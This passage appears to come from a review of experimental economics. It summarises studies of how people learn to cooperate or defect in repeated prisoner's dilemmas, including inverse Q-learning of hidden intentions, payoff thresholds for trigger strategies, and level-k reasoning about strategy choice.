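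Hausladen and colleagues first grouped participants by the shape of their contributions over time, using a method that can stretch or shift one series to match another. Two people who both stop contributing after a disappointment then count as similar, even if one was disappointed in round 3 and the other in round 8. Next, they used inverse Q-learning, which starts from the choices and infers what rewards would make them sensible. Researchers normally do the reverse, assuming that the payoff is the reward and estimating how a player learns from it. The model allowed each person to switch between two hidden intentions, one cooperative and one not.

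The method identified steady cooperators and steady free riders, and classified 21.4 percent of participants as "Switchers", who often reversed their intentions. Switchers' defections tended to be brief, so partners who waited could avoid an unnecessary breakdown of cooperation. Hausladen and colleagues argue that gradual reinforcement learning doesn't explain such sharp reversals. That seems right for rules that change behavior in small steps, but a player who follows win-stay, lose-shift also reverses abruptly. An "intention" here is a hidden state that helps predict choices, and a person could enter it after either a bad payoff or a change of heart.

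### Learning from one partner to the next

In most of these experiments, players learned within a single long relationship. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette instead had people play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and for an uncertain number of rounds. In 2011 they reported that experienced players cooperated a lot in some of these games and very little in others, and that cooperation often failed to take hold even when it could be an equilibrium.

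The payoffs show why players may not cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. In their games, mutual defection paid 25 each, exploiting a cooperator paid 50, and being exploited paid 12. Suppose players either always defect or use a trigger strategy. Suppose also that the chance of another round is always three in four, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Against a player who always defects, another defector earns 100 on average and a trigger player earns 87.

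| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Two trigger players earn | A defector earns against a trigger player | Share of trigger players above which the trigger strategy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 125 | 81% |
| 40 | 160 | 125 | 27% |
| 48 | 192 | 125 | 16% |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in all three games, since 128 is more than 125. But in the first game, a player who cooperates will probably earn less than by defecting unless at least four out of five others also cooperate. Players who learn from their early earnings will then drift towards defection. In the third game, cooperation is worthwhile even if only a few partners cooperate.

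*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) presents a model in which people learn only how to open. Experience and the payoffs affect the first move with each new partner. After that, a player's choice depends only on what both players did in the previous round. The model predicted cooperation in data not used to fit it at least as well as machine-learning methods and models with more parameters. Researchers can also use it to predict how cooperation would change if an experiment ran longer. Its accuracy suggests that much of what people learn in these experiments is whether to cooperate in the first round, and that the way they respond to a partner changes little.

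Researchers can ask people directly what strategies they have in mind. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, analysed 25 repeated dilemmas with the same payoffs, played by 394 students. At the start of each game, the students picked one of ten strategies, which a computer then played for them. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy.

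The fixed list is open to Hanaki and colleagues' objection, though here the players are real people. Eight of the ten strategies were those estimated to be most common in ordinary round-by-round play. Earlier studies also found that people who pick a strategy in advance choose much the same ones as people who decide each round. The list could still keep someone from using an unusual strategy, but it doesn't seem to distort behaviour much.

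Gill and Rosokha studied how far people reason about each other's strategies. In their model, a level-1 player expects others to pick from the list at random and chooses a strategy that does well against random choices. A level-2 player expects others to be level-1 and responds to them. The stated beliefs matter because two people who both always defect may have different reasons, one expecting random strategies and the other expecting constant defection. A substantial share of the students fitted one of the two levels. Those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be level-2 than level-1, and more students were level-2 in the last game than in the first.

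None of this reasoning appears in a pure reinforcement model, but the same students also responded to rewards. In a 2024 analysis of the experiment, Gill and Rosokha found that students who had met a cooperative opponent cooperated more afterwards and expected more cooperation from others. The good payoff could have strengthened the cooperative strategy directly, or the meeting could have changed the students' expectations and, through them, their choices. Because the students stated their beliefs only in the first and last games, the data can't show which change came first.
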